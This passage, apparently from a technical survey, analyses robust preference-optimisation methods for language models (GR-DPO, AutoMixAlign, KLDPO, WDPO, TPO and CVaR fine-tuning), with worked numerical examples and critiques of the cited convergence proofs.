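The target is a margin of 1/2 for every β. If only the last layer changes and the reference policy is uniform, the policy update becomes a weighted linear regression with an exact solution. Each row of the matrix S is the difference φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l) for one pair, and the diagonal matrix W gives that pair the weight α_g/N_g:

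$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,(S^\top W S)^{-1}S^\top W\mathbf{1}.$$

The algorithm computes every group's loss, updates the weights, solves the regression and repeats.

The size of this loss depends heavily on β, so the choice of step size depends on β too. In the survey experiment β was 0.01, so a margin of zero gives a loss of 2,500, compared with 0.693 under DPO. China had the fewest questions of the five countries, 309 out of 2,539. With a step size of 5×10⁻⁷ for the weights, one Chinese pair with a margin of zero raises China's weight by about 1%.

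A squared loss also changes which group counts as the worst. A margin of 1.5 gives the same loss as a margin of −0.5, although only the first ranks the responses correctly. The adversary in GR-IPO can therefore put its weight on a group whose responses the policy already ranks correctly but by too large a margin.

### Comparing groups by raw loss or by excess loss

Worst-group training uses high loss as a sign that a group is neglected, which can mislead because groups differ in how low their loss can go. If annotators pick the better response 95% of the time, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.20, whereas at 60% it is 0.67. Training cannot remove this difference because it comes from disagreement in the labels.

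Suppose the annotators for group D choose at random, so no policy can bring the group's expected loss on new labels below 0.693. GR-DPO would help at first by lowering this loss from 1.5 to, say, 0.70. Suppose group C's loss is then 0.60, and a model trained only on C would reach 0.30. C has far more room to improve, but D still has the higher raw loss, so the adversary keeps moving weight to D, where the policy can only lower the expected loss by at most another 0.007 or memorise random labels.

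Excess loss removes this bias. It is the group's loss minus the loss of a model trained for that group alone, so it is 0.30 for C and 0.007 for D. In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) justify it with a standard decomposition from He and colleagues' work on multi-task learning. The decomposition splits a model's expected loss into three parts: irreducible loss from label noise, loss from the limits of the model family, and the model's distance from the best member of that family. Subtracting the best achievable loss removes the part due to noise. Corrado and colleagues argue that the model family adds little error for large language models, so the remainder is roughly how much the model can still improve.

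The subtraction is only as accurate as the estimate of the best achievable loss, and a specialist model can put that loss too low or too high. If the specialist memorises random labels, its training loss drops far below 0.693 and the group appears to have room for improvement that does not exist. If it has too little data, its loss stays high and the group appears fully trained when it isn't. Rare groups are especially prone to the second error. Corrado and colleagues train each specialist for three epochs in batches of 256 pairs, so a group with 250 pairs gets only about three updates. Such a specialist would hardly differ from the reference policy, so matching its loss would show little learning. A developer can add data from a related group, and Corrado and colleagues mention the possibility of training one specialist on two tasks.

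### How AutoMixAlign trains toward specialists

AutoMixAlign first trains a specialist π_g on each group with ordinary DPO. It then trains one generalist to match all the specialists. Ideally, the generalist's average loss on each group would be no higher than the specialist's. Corrado and colleagues turn this requirement into a penalty on the largest shortfall:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{D}_g}\max\{\ell(\pi;z)-\ell(\pi_g;z),\,0\}.$$

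The inner maximum clips the excess loss at zero, so a pair contributes no gradient if the generalist already matches the specialist on it. This keeps training from fitting a group more closely than its specialist does, which Corrado and colleagues regard as overfitting.

They first considered clipping each group's average excess loss. A small batch gives a biased gradient for that loss, so they clipped each pair's excess loss before averaging, which gives an upper bound on the group-level version. The bound can be loose because it penalizes the generalist for every pair on which it does worse than the specialist, even if it does better on others. If the specialist's losses on two pairs are 0.2 and 0.6 and the generalist's are 0.6 and 0.2, their average losses are equal, but the clipped excess losses are 0.4 and 0, which average 0.2.

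Corrado and colleagues propose two algorithms for this objective that increase a group's weight exponentially with its clipped excess loss. AMA-R, the reweighting version, samples all groups equally often and multiplies each group's loss by its weight. AMA-S, the resampling version, uses the weights as sampling probabilities and counts every sampled pair equally in the loss. To correct for sampling low-weight groups less often, it divides a group's excess loss by the group's weight before the exponential update, a technique from the bandit algorithm EXP3. Both algorithms mix the weights with a uniform distribution, which made up 10% of the mixture in the experiments. With four groups, this keeps each group's weight at 0.025 or higher.

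Reweighting wastes computation when the weights are very unequal, because the model still processes pairs that barely affect the update. To show this, Corrado and colleagues put 10,000 safety pairs in one group and made ten copies of a set of 250 coding pairs, treating each copy as a separate group. AMA-R drew only one pair in eleven from the safety group, about 1,136 per epoch. AMA-S could draw more, and reached almost 100% non-toxic responses, while AMA-R peaked at 90%. The experiment also shows that when an algorithm samples every group equally, duplicate groups can reduce the share of samples drawn from other groups.

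Both algorithms have guarantees of order T^(−1/2) in the convex case. AMA-R's guarantee follows from earlier work on group DRO by Sagawa and colleagues. Corrado and colleagues prove AMA-S's guarantee by bounding how much each player in the game loses compared with its best fixed choice in hindsight. Their proof uses the raw loss rather than the clipped excess loss. This difference seems minor, since subtracting a constant from a convex function and clipping the result at zero leaves it convex. The proof also makes half of the sampling distribution uniform, whereas the experiments made only a tenth uniform, and a language model's loss is not convex.

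Training the specialists doubles the total training compute. If every pair belongs to exactly one group, training all the specialists takes as many updates as one ordinary DPO run over the full dataset for the same number of epochs, and the generalist takes as many again. The factor of two does not depend on the number of groups, but it rises if groups overlap. The specialists can train in parallel, and their losses need computing only once, so they don't have to stay in memory while the generalist trains. Corrado and colleagues point out that developers already use far more compute to test data mixtures. They also list substitutes from other work that need less compute, such as estimating the specialists' losses with much smaller models.

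### Where the groups come from

The simplest source of group labels is metadata. Ramesh and colleagues use the respondents' countries, and Corrado and colleagues treat each dataset as a task, so one group contains comparisons about safety and another contains comparisons about code. These labels come with the data and are easy to interpret, but they reflect how the data was collected and may not match the kinds of prompts on which the model fails. Corrado and colleagues leave the best way to divide data into tasks as an open question and suggest that another language model could classify the prompts.

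Ramesh and colleagues assume the groups are known, and suggest clustering, feature analysis or expert advice when they are not. Clustering needs a measure of similarity between prompts, so it has the same weakness as the Wasserstein distance. Prompts on one topic may end up in the same cluster even though the policy handles some of them well and others badly.

A third approach defines groups by the model's performance. Panaganti and colleagues argue that labels such as "Level 5" in a maths dataset often don't match how hard the problems are for a given model. They sample eight responses to each problem, record whether at least one is correct, and average this result over recent attempts. Problems with an average below 0.1 form one group, those from 0.1 to 0.2 the next, and so on. As the model improves, problems move between groups, but only after their average has crossed a boundary by some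 margin, so that random noise does not move them back and forth. Because the groups change during training, the convergence results for fixed groups apply at most within a single step.

Difficulty groups need no group labels, and Panaganti and colleagues expect them to work for code and creative writing as well as maths. It is doubtful that they would work for preference data, because a maths answer can be checked for correctness but a preference pair can only be checked against an annotator's choice. A developer could group pairs by how often the policy's preference matches that choice, but the hardest group would then include mislabelled pairs as well as those that training has neglected.

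Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning on maths problems has some protection against hopeless cases. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Panaganti and colleagues build on, scores each response relative to the mean reward of several responses to the same problem. If all of them fail, each gets a relative score of zero, and giving the problem more weight does not increase the reward part of the gradient. In DPO, a mislabelled pair has almost the largest possible gradient factor when the policy confidently ranks the two responses correctly, against the label, and a larger group weight multiplies that factor.

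### Subpopulations that the groups miss

Suppose a harmed subpopulation makes up a fraction s_g of each group g. Since the adversary can change only the groups' weights α_g, the subpopulation's share of the training objective is Σα_g s_g, which cannot exceed the largest s_g. If the developer gives the subpopulation its own group, that maximum is 1.

Splitting the subpopulation evenly among the groups removes this protection. Suppose 4% of all prompts come from speakers of a regional dialect, the policy has a loss of 2.0 on them and 0.4 on everyone else, and the developer has grouped the prompts by topic. If each topic contains 4% dialect prompts, every group has a loss of 0.464. The adversary's choice of weights then has no effect on the weighted loss and cannot raise the dialect's share above 4%. GR-DPO amounts to an average over topics, even though the loss on dialect prompts is five times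 the loss on the others.

Hiding the subpopulation within one group can be worse, because training may then harm it further without affecting the objective. In the running example, the hidden minority is 2% of group A and has a loss of 3.0. If training has lowered the worst group's loss to 0.9, group A's average loss of 0.3 could triple before A became the worst group. If the whole increase fell on the hidden 2%, their loss could reach 33. More generally, a worst-group loss of L guarantees only that a subpopulation's loss within group g is at most L/s_g, which is a weak bound when s_g is small.

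Excess loss does not solve this, because the specialist for group A also trains on an average dominated by the other 98%. If the specialist's loss on the hidden prompts is also 3.0, the generalist's excess loss there is zero, and AutoMixAlign treats those prompts as learned. Grouping by difficulty could put the hidden prompts together if the difficulty measure reflects the policy's failures on them.

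Another response is to define more groups, for example one for every combination of language, topic and type of user. Five languages, eight topics and four types of user would make 160 groups, with about 62 pairs in each if the dataset had 10,000. If the loss of individual pairs has a standard deviation of 0.5, a group's average loss has a standard error of 0.06. Even if the policy served all 160 groups equally well, the highest group loss would, on average, be about 0.17 above the mean by chance. The adversary would then shift weight toward groups whose losses were high only because of sampling noise. So a developer can use fine groups only where there are enough pairs to measure each one, which is seldom the case for rare prompts.

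## Training for shifted prompt distributions without named groups

If a rare kind of prompt has no label, or too few pairs to form a group, a developer can let the adversary reweight or alter individual records. The adversary's changes must still be limited, and the distance used to limit them determines which prompts training protects. Most distances in use are easy to compute but don't measure how similar two prompts are.

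### Reweighting each batch within a total variation ball

Mandal and colleagues put a worst case into both stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback. With P for the training distribution and TV for total variation, the first stage fits a reward model:

$$\min_r\;\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim Q}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The second stage trains the policy on the fitted reward r̂:

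$$\max_\pi\;\min_{Q:\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\right].$$

Their robust version of DPO replaces both stages with one:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim Q}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big].$$

Only the policy objective confines the adversary to prompts.

The algorithm solves the adversary's problem separately for each batch. It draws n records, computes their losses ℓ_i, and finds the weights q_i that maximise Σq_iℓ_i while staying within ρ of the uniform weights 1/n. It then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Mandal and colleagues find the weights with a general convex solver, but sorting the losses would be enough, because the solution moves a total weight of ρ from the records with the lowest losses to the record with the highest.

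Suppose a batch has ten records, seven with a loss of 0.3 and one each with losses of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5. With ρ = 0.2, two of the records with a loss of 0.3 get zero weight, and the hardest record's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The batch loss rises from 0.50 to 0.74. The record with a loss of 0.9 keeps its weight of 0.1. In a batch of 64 with the same ρ, the hardest record would have almost 14 times its uniform weight, so a single annotation mistake could dominate the update.

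The batch also has to contain the rare prompts. In the running example, group D supplies 1% of the records, so a batch of 64 includes a record from D only 47% of the time. The true worst-case loss at ρ = 0.1 is 0.458. If every record had its group's average loss, the adversary would reach 0.379 on average with batches of 16, 0.421 with batches of 64 and 0.453 with batches of 256. Training with small batches therefore prepares the model for a milder shift than the chosen radius allows.

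In the policy stage, the adversary gives extra weight to the prompt whose response has the lowest KL-regularised reward. The algorithm samples only one response per prompt, so an unlucky draw can make an easy prompt look hard. A deeper problem is that rewards on different prompts have no common zero, because preference data determine only the differences between responses to the same prompt. A reward model might therefore score every response to a maths question 2 points below every response to small talk. The adversary would then put its weight on maths even if the policy already answered those questions as well as it could. Subtracting the reference policy's average reward on each prompt would remove this arbitrary offset.

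Total variation does not account for how similar two prompts are. Mandal and colleagues suggest trying distances designed for text and say the interesting question is how to devise one.

### What the convergence results assume

Mandal and colleagues state guarantees for all three objectives. For the reward stage, they assume the reward is a linear function of known, bounded features, which makes the loss convex. After order 1/ε² steps, with batches of order 1/ε² up to a logarithmic factor, the robust loss should be within order ε of its minimum. Halving the error roughly quadruples both the number of steps and the batch size, so it takes about sixteen times as many records in total. The guarantee for robust DPO has the same orders and assumes a log-linear policy, in which a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a linear score.

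Both results depend on a bound on the gap between the true robust loss and its average value over batches of size n. If no loss exceeds B, the claimed bound is

$$3B(1+2\rho)\sqrt{\frac{4+\log n}{n}}.$$

The proof of this bound wrongly assumes that the root mean square of the adversary's reweighting r, the ratio of new to old probability, is no larger than its mean. The root mean square is in fact at least as large as the mean, and the bound can fail. One counterexample is a loss that equals B on a share 1/n² of records and zero on the rest. The adversary can move a share ρ of the probability to the records with loss B, so the true robust loss is at least ρB. A batch of n records contains one of these with probability at most 1/n, so the average batch loss is at most B/n. The gap between the true robust loss and the average batch loss stays close to ρB for large n, while the claimed bound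 shrinks to zero.

The gap never exceeds ρB, so the bound is informative only when it is below ρB. At ρ = 0.1, this requires batches of about 18,000 records, and the counterexample applies at that size. The problem arises because total variation lets the adversary concentrate weight on records too rare to appear in a batch. A chi-squared ball limits the mean square of r directly. Levy and colleagues proved a similar bound for this ball in earlier work, which Mandal and colleagues build on.

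The policy result uses a natural policy gradient, which scales each update by how much it changes the response probabilities. The number of steps grows as log(1/ε), but the batch size grows as 1/ε⁴. The assumptions include bounded rewards, a log-linear policy that overlaps with the optimal one, and a probability of at least ν for every prompt. The required batch size also grows as 1/ν², which is a factor of 100 million if the rarest prompt has a probability of one in 10,000.

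The policy result also assumes that every record in a batch keeps some minimum positive weight. The worst-case weights violate this once nρ reaches 1, which at ρ = 0.1 takes a batch of ten, because the easiest record then loses all its weight. The theorem also doesn't cover the algorithm used in the experiments, where Mandal and colleagues replaced the natural gradient with a reweighted form of PPO. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect the method to work, though the experiments still test whether it does.

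### Exponential weights in KLDPO and DoRA

Xu and colleagues developed KLDPO, which spreads the adversary's extra weight over many records. Its weights p_i solve

$$\max_p\;\sum_i p_i\ell_i-\tau\sum_i p_i\log(np_i),\qquad \sum_i p_i=1.$$

The second term penalizes the adversary by τ times the KL divergence, in nats, of its weights from uniform. Setting the derivative to zero gives p_i ∝ exp(ℓ_i/τ). The published algorithm subtracts the mean loss inside the exponential, but this scales every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

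The developer sets τ rather than the radius ρ, so the size of the ball changes during training. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy and every record has a loss of 0.693, so all the weights are equal and KLDPO takes the same step as DPO. As the losses spread out, a fixed τ corresponds to a larger ball. In the running example, lowering τ from 0.58 to 0.1 would widen the ball from 0.1 to 4.56 nats and give group D 99.4% of the weight. Xu and colleagues used τ from 0.005 to 0.1 in their leaderboard experiments. If losses within a batch vary even half as much as in the example, training with these values comes close to training on the worst record alone.

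The weights shift prompts, responses and labels jointly and depend only on loss, so two records with similar losses get similar weights even if their prompts have nothing in common. This distance therefore doesn't measure differences between prompts any better than total variation does.

DoRA, which Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, introduced, tries to keep bad records from dominating these exponential weights. It multiplies each loss by a calibration factor h(z):

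$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\left[\exp\left(\frac{h(z)\,\ell(\pi;z)}{\lambda}\right)\right].$$

The factor h comes from classifiers trained to recognise responses that people prefer. It is large when the responses in a record resemble the preferred ones and small when they resemble lower-quality synthetic text. Each record's weight in the gradient is proportional to h·exp(hℓ/λ), where ℓ is the record's loss. With λ = 1, the setting in the experiments, a record with a loss of 1.5 has about six times as much weight if its factor is 1 as it does if its factor is 0.4.

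DoRA addresses a shift in the responses that arises when training data mix human and synthetic text, but it does not model a shift in the prompts. Zhu and colleagues trained their classifiers to separate each dataset's chosen responses from the others, so common prompts largely determine what counts as a good response. If the classifiers are unreliable on a rare language, they could give low factors to good examples in that language and reduce their influence further.

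### The gradient penalty in WDPO

WDPO, the other method by Xu and colleagues, uses a Wasserstein ball. The adversary can now alter a record slightly instead of only changing its weight. If it moves record z_i by a small vector δ_i, the loss changes by about ∇_zℓ(z_i)·δ_i. Under a Wasserstein distance of order 2, the budget applies to the mean squared movement, so the adversary's problem is roughly

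$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac1n\sum_i\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\cdot\delta_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\frac1n\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2\le\rho^2.$$

The best choice moves each record along its own gradient, and moves records with steeper gradients further. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the resulting increase in loss is ρ times the root mean square of the gradient lengths. Adding it to the DPO loss gives the WDPO objective:

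$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm WDPO}=\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO}+\rho\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\|^2}.$$

For two records with gradient lengths 1 and 3 and a radius of 0.1, the penalty is 0.22. The adversary moves the first by 0.045 and the second by 0.134. Since the gradient of the loss is −σ(−m) times the gradient of the margin, the penalty mostly affects pairs that the policy ranks wrongly or with little confidence. It discourages the policy from changing its margin on these pairs when the text changes slightly.

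The approximation relies on a result by Gao and colleagues that lets the radius shrink in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 records, the radius is about 0.01, up to a constant. At a radius of 0.01, the adversary could move only one of the 10,000 records by a distance of 1, because the mean squared distance moved can be at most 0.0001. The full Wasserstein ball covers joint shifts in prompts, responses and labels, but the penalty measures only the effect of small movements. If flipping a label or moving to another topic counts as a distance of 1, those shifts have almost no effect on the objective.

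A gradient can be taken with respect to text only after a model turns the text into vectors, so the choice of vectors determines which prompts count as neighbours. The penalty may help with rewordings if the vectors place paraphrases close together, but it gives no reason to expect protection for a new language or task. It also requires differentiating a gradient, which adds computation to each step. Xu and colleagues had limited computing resources, so they trained their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, only with KLDPO.

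### How fast the robust estimates converge

Xu and colleagues also ask how close the policy trained on n records comes to the policy that would minimise the same robust loss on unlimited data. They assume a log-linear policy with parameters θ of length at most B. For WDPO they prove that, with probability at least 1−δ,

$$\|\hat\theta_n-\theta^*\|^2\le\sqrt{\frac{8K^2\log(2/\delta)}{\gamma^2\lambda^2 n}},\qquad K=\log\big(1+e^{4\beta B}\big),\quad \gamma=\frac{\beta^2e^{4\beta B}}{(1+e^{4\beta B})^2}.$$

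The left-hand side is a squared distance, so the distance itself shrinks as n^(−1/4). KLDPO has the same rate, with a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

The robust loss measured on n records differs from the true robust loss by order n^(−1/2). Strong convexity turns this small difference in loss into a small squared distance between parameters, and taking the square root gives the n^(−1/4) rate. For ordinary DPO, Xu and colleagues work with the gradient directly and get n^(−1/2). Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes sixteen times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for DPO. Both rates are upper bounds on the error, so they do not prove that robust training is slower. Xu and colleagues leave a better analysis as an open question.

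At realistic dataset sizes, the bound's constants matter more than its rate. λ measures how well the data cover every direction in the feature space, and the same value must hold for every distribution in the ball. Since the features have length at most 1, a λ of 0.1 is possible only with 40 features or fewer. Even then, with β = 0.1 and B = 10, the bound guarantees an error below 1 with 95% confidence only with about 1.5 trillion pairs.

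The coverage assumption also limits the shifts to which the guarantee applies. A population that sends only one prompt with one pair of responses covers a single direction, so any ball containing it has λ = 0 when there are two or more features. The guarantee therefore excludes the most concentrated populations, even if the objective allows them.

### The three levels of TPO

The methods above use one radius to limit all of the adversary's changes combined. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses three separate radii, for changes to the shares of groups, the prompts within each group, and the labels on each pair. Because the limits are separate, training can find the worst labels first, then the worst prompts, then the worst group shares.

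For the labels, let ρ_S be the largest probability with which the adversary may flip a recorded preference. A flip changes the loss from −log σ(m) to −log σ(−m), a difference of exactly m. The adversary gains from this only when m is positive, so the robust loss is

$$\bar\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)+\rho_S\max\{m,0\}.$$

For a positive margin the derivative is ρ_S − 1/(1+e^m). Setting it to zero gives the best margin,

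$$m^*=\log\frac{1-\rho_S}{\rho_S}\qquad\text{for }0<\rho_S<\tfrac12.$$

A radius ρ_S of 0.01 gives a target margin of 4.60, 0.05 gives 2.94 and 0.2 gives 1.39. At ρ_S = 0, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, as in DPO. At ρ_S ≥ 0.5, the best margin is zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair. Unlike DPO-PRO, this penalty works when each pair has only one label. The loss is the same as the two-response case of the listwise method by Wu, Qian and colleagues. It limits overconfidence in the labels but does not depend on how prompts differ.

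The prompt level replaces each prompt by its embedding h, a vector that represents the text, and adds a perturbation δ. The adversary pays half the squared length of δ and may not change the responses. With a price γ on movement, its problem for each record is

$$\max_\delta\Big\{\bar\ell(h+\delta,y_w,y_l)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2\Big\}.$$

If the loss is locally linear with a gradient of length 0.4 and γ = 2, the best perturbation has length 0.2, raises the loss by 0.08 and incurs a penalty of 0.04. In theory, training should also find the γ that matches the prompt radius ρ_X. Jian and Yang instead fix γ and cap the squared length of every perturbation at 2ρ_X. The cap stops the adversary from using the whole group's budget on a few prompts, which the original ball would allow. They approximate the maximum with a few steps of gradient ascent.

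Holding the responses fixed assumes that the preferred response stays better as the prompt changes. That is reasonable when the change is a synonym or a spelling mistake. But suppose the prompt is to convert 30 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the preferred response is 86. If the same question about 40 degrees has a nearby embedding, training pushes the policy to prefer 86 there too, although the right answer is 104. Distance in the embedding space is useful only where the same response is better for nearby prompts.

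At the group level, the adversary can move the group shares within a total variation ball around their training values. This worst case is narrower than GR-DPO's, since a radius of 0.1 caps group D's share at 0.11. Training updates the weights exponentially, as in GR-DPO, and then moves them back into the ball.

TPO needs groups but not human labels for them. Jian and Yang tested it on a dataset of emotional text, using K-means clustering to assign each record to the nearest of six cluster centres. They clustered embeddings of the prompts and responses together, so the groups may reflect differences in the responses as well as the prompts. A subpopulation spread across several clusters remains hidden, as it would if it were spread across several named groups.

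Jian and Yang prove that the error in the parameters shrinks as n_min^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, where n_min is the number of pairs in the smallest group. With 10,000 pairs divided as in the running example, group D has 100. Ignoring constants, the rate gives 0.32 for 100 pairs and 0.10 for 10,000. Dividing the data more finely weakens the guarantee, which limits how far a developer can search for neglected prompts.

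The proof uses the largest estimation error of any group, even if the adversary can give that group at most 11% of the weight. Weighting the errors by the weights the ball allows would probably reduce the dependence on tiny groups. The guarantee also assumes a log-linear policy and an exact solution for a fixed penalty γ, so it does not cover the few gradient steps used in training.

### Risk over prompts, responses and returns

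CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, also needs no group labels, but its effect on rare prompts depends on what the developer ranks to find that fraction. The developer can rank prompts by average reward, rank individual responses from all prompts together, or rank the responses to each prompt separately.

Suppose 90% of prompts are easy, and the policy earns a reward of 1 on them with probability 0.95 and −1 otherwise. It always earns 0.2 on the remaining 10%. The ordinary average is 0.83. With α = 0.1, the three rankings give different values and weight the hard prompts differently.

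| What the tail contains | CVaR | Weight on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The worst 10% of prompts, by average reward | 0.20 | 100% |
| The worst 10% of all responses, pooled across prompts | −0.34 | 55% |
| The worst 10% of responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.02 | 10% |

Only the first objective concentrates entirely on the prompts where the policy does worst on average. The second also gives weight to rare failures on easy prompts, and the third leaves every prompt's original weight unchanged.

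Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) use the pooled form in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Their algorithm samples one response to each prompt in a batch and computes its return, which is the total reward after the KL penalty. Late in training, it updates the policy only on the fraction α of responses with the lowest returns. Doing this from the start would deprive the policy of successful examples, so they begin with a model fine-tuned on positive text and introduce the selection gradually. For example, a run of 100 iterations with α = 0.4 might use full batches until iteration 30, about 70% of each batch at iteration 62 and 40% from iteration 95.

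Pooling works best when rewards mean the same thing on every prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues train models to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity, and a classifier scores the results. These scores are comparable across prompts, and a hostile opening makes a low score more likely, so the tail should contain many of the difficult prompts. With a reward model fitted to preferences, the lowest returns might instead come from prompts that the reward model scores low regardless of difficulty.

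Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, take CVaR over the responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. They describe the earlier method in the same way, although Chaudhary and colleagues define theirs over pooled returns. Their own method trains one policy that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution after training. For a prompt x with random return G, it relies on the identity

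$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-G,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best threshold η is the return below which a share α of the responses falls. A small network, trained together with the policy, predicts it from the prompt and α. Liu and colleagues also prove that if the policy is within ε of the best at training levels of α no more than h apart, its shortfall at any level between them is at most ε + 2Lh, for a constant L.

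This design avoids comparing rewards across prompts, since adding a constant to one prompt's rewards shifts all its returns equally. But it does not protect against a new mix of prompts, because lowering α puts more weight on the policy's worst responses to each prompt without changing the weight of the prompt itself. A prompt that makes up 1% of the data still contributes 1% of the objective.

To apply CVaR to prompts, a developer would have to sample several responses to each prompt, average their returns, and train on the prompts with the lowest averages. Subtracting the reference policy's average return would make the prompts easier to compare, but the policy could still improve more on some prompts than on others. With only a few responses per prompt, the ranking would also depend partly on which responses happened to be sampled.

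## When a worst-case objective changes the trained model

GR-DPO and the DRO methods train on a harder mix of prompts than the one in the data, but this does not necessarily change the resulting policy. If a policy could set its responses to each prompt independently, the policy that is best on average would also be best in the worst case. Robust training can help only where real training does not meet this condition.

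### If the policy were free on every prompt

Let J_x(π) be the KL-regularised reward on prompt x. It equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*), as derived in the first section, so it is highest at π\*.

The argument that robustness changes nothing has three premises:

1. J_x depends only on the policy's responses to x.
2. The developer can choose the responses to each prompt without affecting any other prompt.
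3. The adversary changes how often prompts occur, but not the rewards on them.

Under these premises, π\* maximises J_x on all prompts at once. It therefore has the highest expected reward under every distribution Q that the adversary might pick, and taking the minimum over Q preserves the inequality:

$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[J_x(\pi)]\;\le\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[J_x(\pi^*)]\qquad\text{for every }\pi.$$

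So π\* solves the max-min problem for any ambiguity set over prompts, and ordinary training already aims at it.

The max-min problem can also have solutions that leave a group worse off than necessary. Suppose the best attainable value is 1 on one group and 3 on another. Any policy that scores 1 on the first group and at least 1 on the second is optimal in the worst case, so raising the second group's value to 3 improves the average but not the worst-case objective.

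The same reasoning applies to the expected DPO loss. If the groups send different prompts, an unconstrained policy trained on unlimited data can reach the lowest possible loss on each prompt, and hence on each group. GR-DPO then gives no improvement over DPO, even though it takes the maximum over groups in the preference loss.

Ramesh and colleagues prove the reward version of this result for groups. Their proof reduces the robust objective to minimising

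$$\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_g\alpha_g\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_g}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)-\log Z(x)\Big].$$

The KL term is never negative and is zero at π\*, so no policy does better than π\*. The proof drops a minus sign, which does not affect the minimiser. The proof works only if the policy class contains π\*, although Ramesh and colleagues state the result for a general class. It does not rule out other optimal policies.

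Their Proposition 2 builds on this result but, as stated, goes beyond what the proof supports. According to the proposition, a developer who fits the reward in the ordinary way and takes the worst case only in the policy objective still arrives at the GR-DPO loss. But ordinary reward fitting averages over groups, so the substitution gives the ordinary DPO loss. In Appendix B.2, the maximum over groups enters when Ramesh and colleagues replace the average reward loss with the worst group's loss. They then observe that making the policy objective robust as well does not change the relation between reward and policy. The proof therefore shows that the whole difference between DPO and GR-DPO comes from the reward loss.

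### The constant that preference data leave open

The term log Z(x) does not affect which policy is best, but it can change which prompts the adversary selects. Preference data determine the rewards on each prompt only up to an additive constant c(x), and β log Z(x) rises or falls with that constant. This can distort the adversary's choice of prompts in the policy stage of Mandal and colleagues' method, which compares rewards across prompts.

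Suppose two groups each have one prompt with two responses, whose rewards are 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each response probability 0.5, and β is 0.5. The policy is already optimal on the first group, with a value of 0.717, but still matches the reference policy on the second, with a value of 0.5. The adversary correctly selects the second group. Subtracting 1 from both rewards in the first group lowers its value to −0.283, so the adversary selects that group instead, even though the policy cannot improve on it.

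In a linear reward model, the kind that Mandal and colleagues analyse, the constant can depend on initialisation. A feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both responses, so it cancels in their reward difference. The gradient for its weight is therefore always zero, and training on the preference data leaves the weight at its starting value.

Subtracting the reference policy's average reward removes the constant, but the adversary can still select the wrong prompt. If the two rewards on a prompt differ by only 0.1, the best possible gain over the reference policy at β = 0.5 is 0.0025, compared with 0.217 when they differ by 1. An adversary that minimizes this gain would select the prompt on which the choice of response hardly matters. A better measure is the shortfall from the best policy, βKL(π‖π\*), which is zero when no further gain is possible. To compute it, a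 developer has to estimate Z(x) or train a specialist for comparison.

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, recommend the same correction for group losses. The corrected loss is in effect the excess loss that AutoMixAlign uses. The DPO loss needs no correction for c(x) because c(x) cancels.

### When the prompt does not reveal the group

As in the earlier 80/20 split, a policy has only one margin for two groups that send the same text. Suppose 90% of the users who send a prompt prefer response A and 10% prefer response B. If m is the margin in favour of A, the majority's loss is log(1+e^(−m)) and the minority's is log(1+e^m). The table shows the margin each objective leads to.

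| Objective | Margin for A | Average loss | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (DPO) | log 9 = 2.197 | 0.325 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.1 | log 4 = 1.386 | 0.362 | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | log 3 = 1.099 | 0.398 | 0.288 | 1.386 |
| Worst group (GR-DPO) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The worst-group objective more than doubles the average loss to make the two groups' losses equal. Its margin of zero keeps the odds of A against B at their reference value. If the reference policy gave B a probability of one in a million, the trained policy would too, and the losses would still be equal.

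If the prompt reveals the group, both losses can approach zero and the conflict disappears. Partial clues also help. If half of the minority's prompts contain a phrase that the majority never uses, the policy can bring the loss on those prompts close to zero, which reduces the lowest attainable worst-group loss from 0.693 to 0.481.

KLDPO changes the margin because its adversary violates the third premise by reweighting whole records, including their labels. Its best margin in this example is (log 9)/(1+1/τ), which shrinks as τ falls but stays positive, so the policy always ranks A above B.

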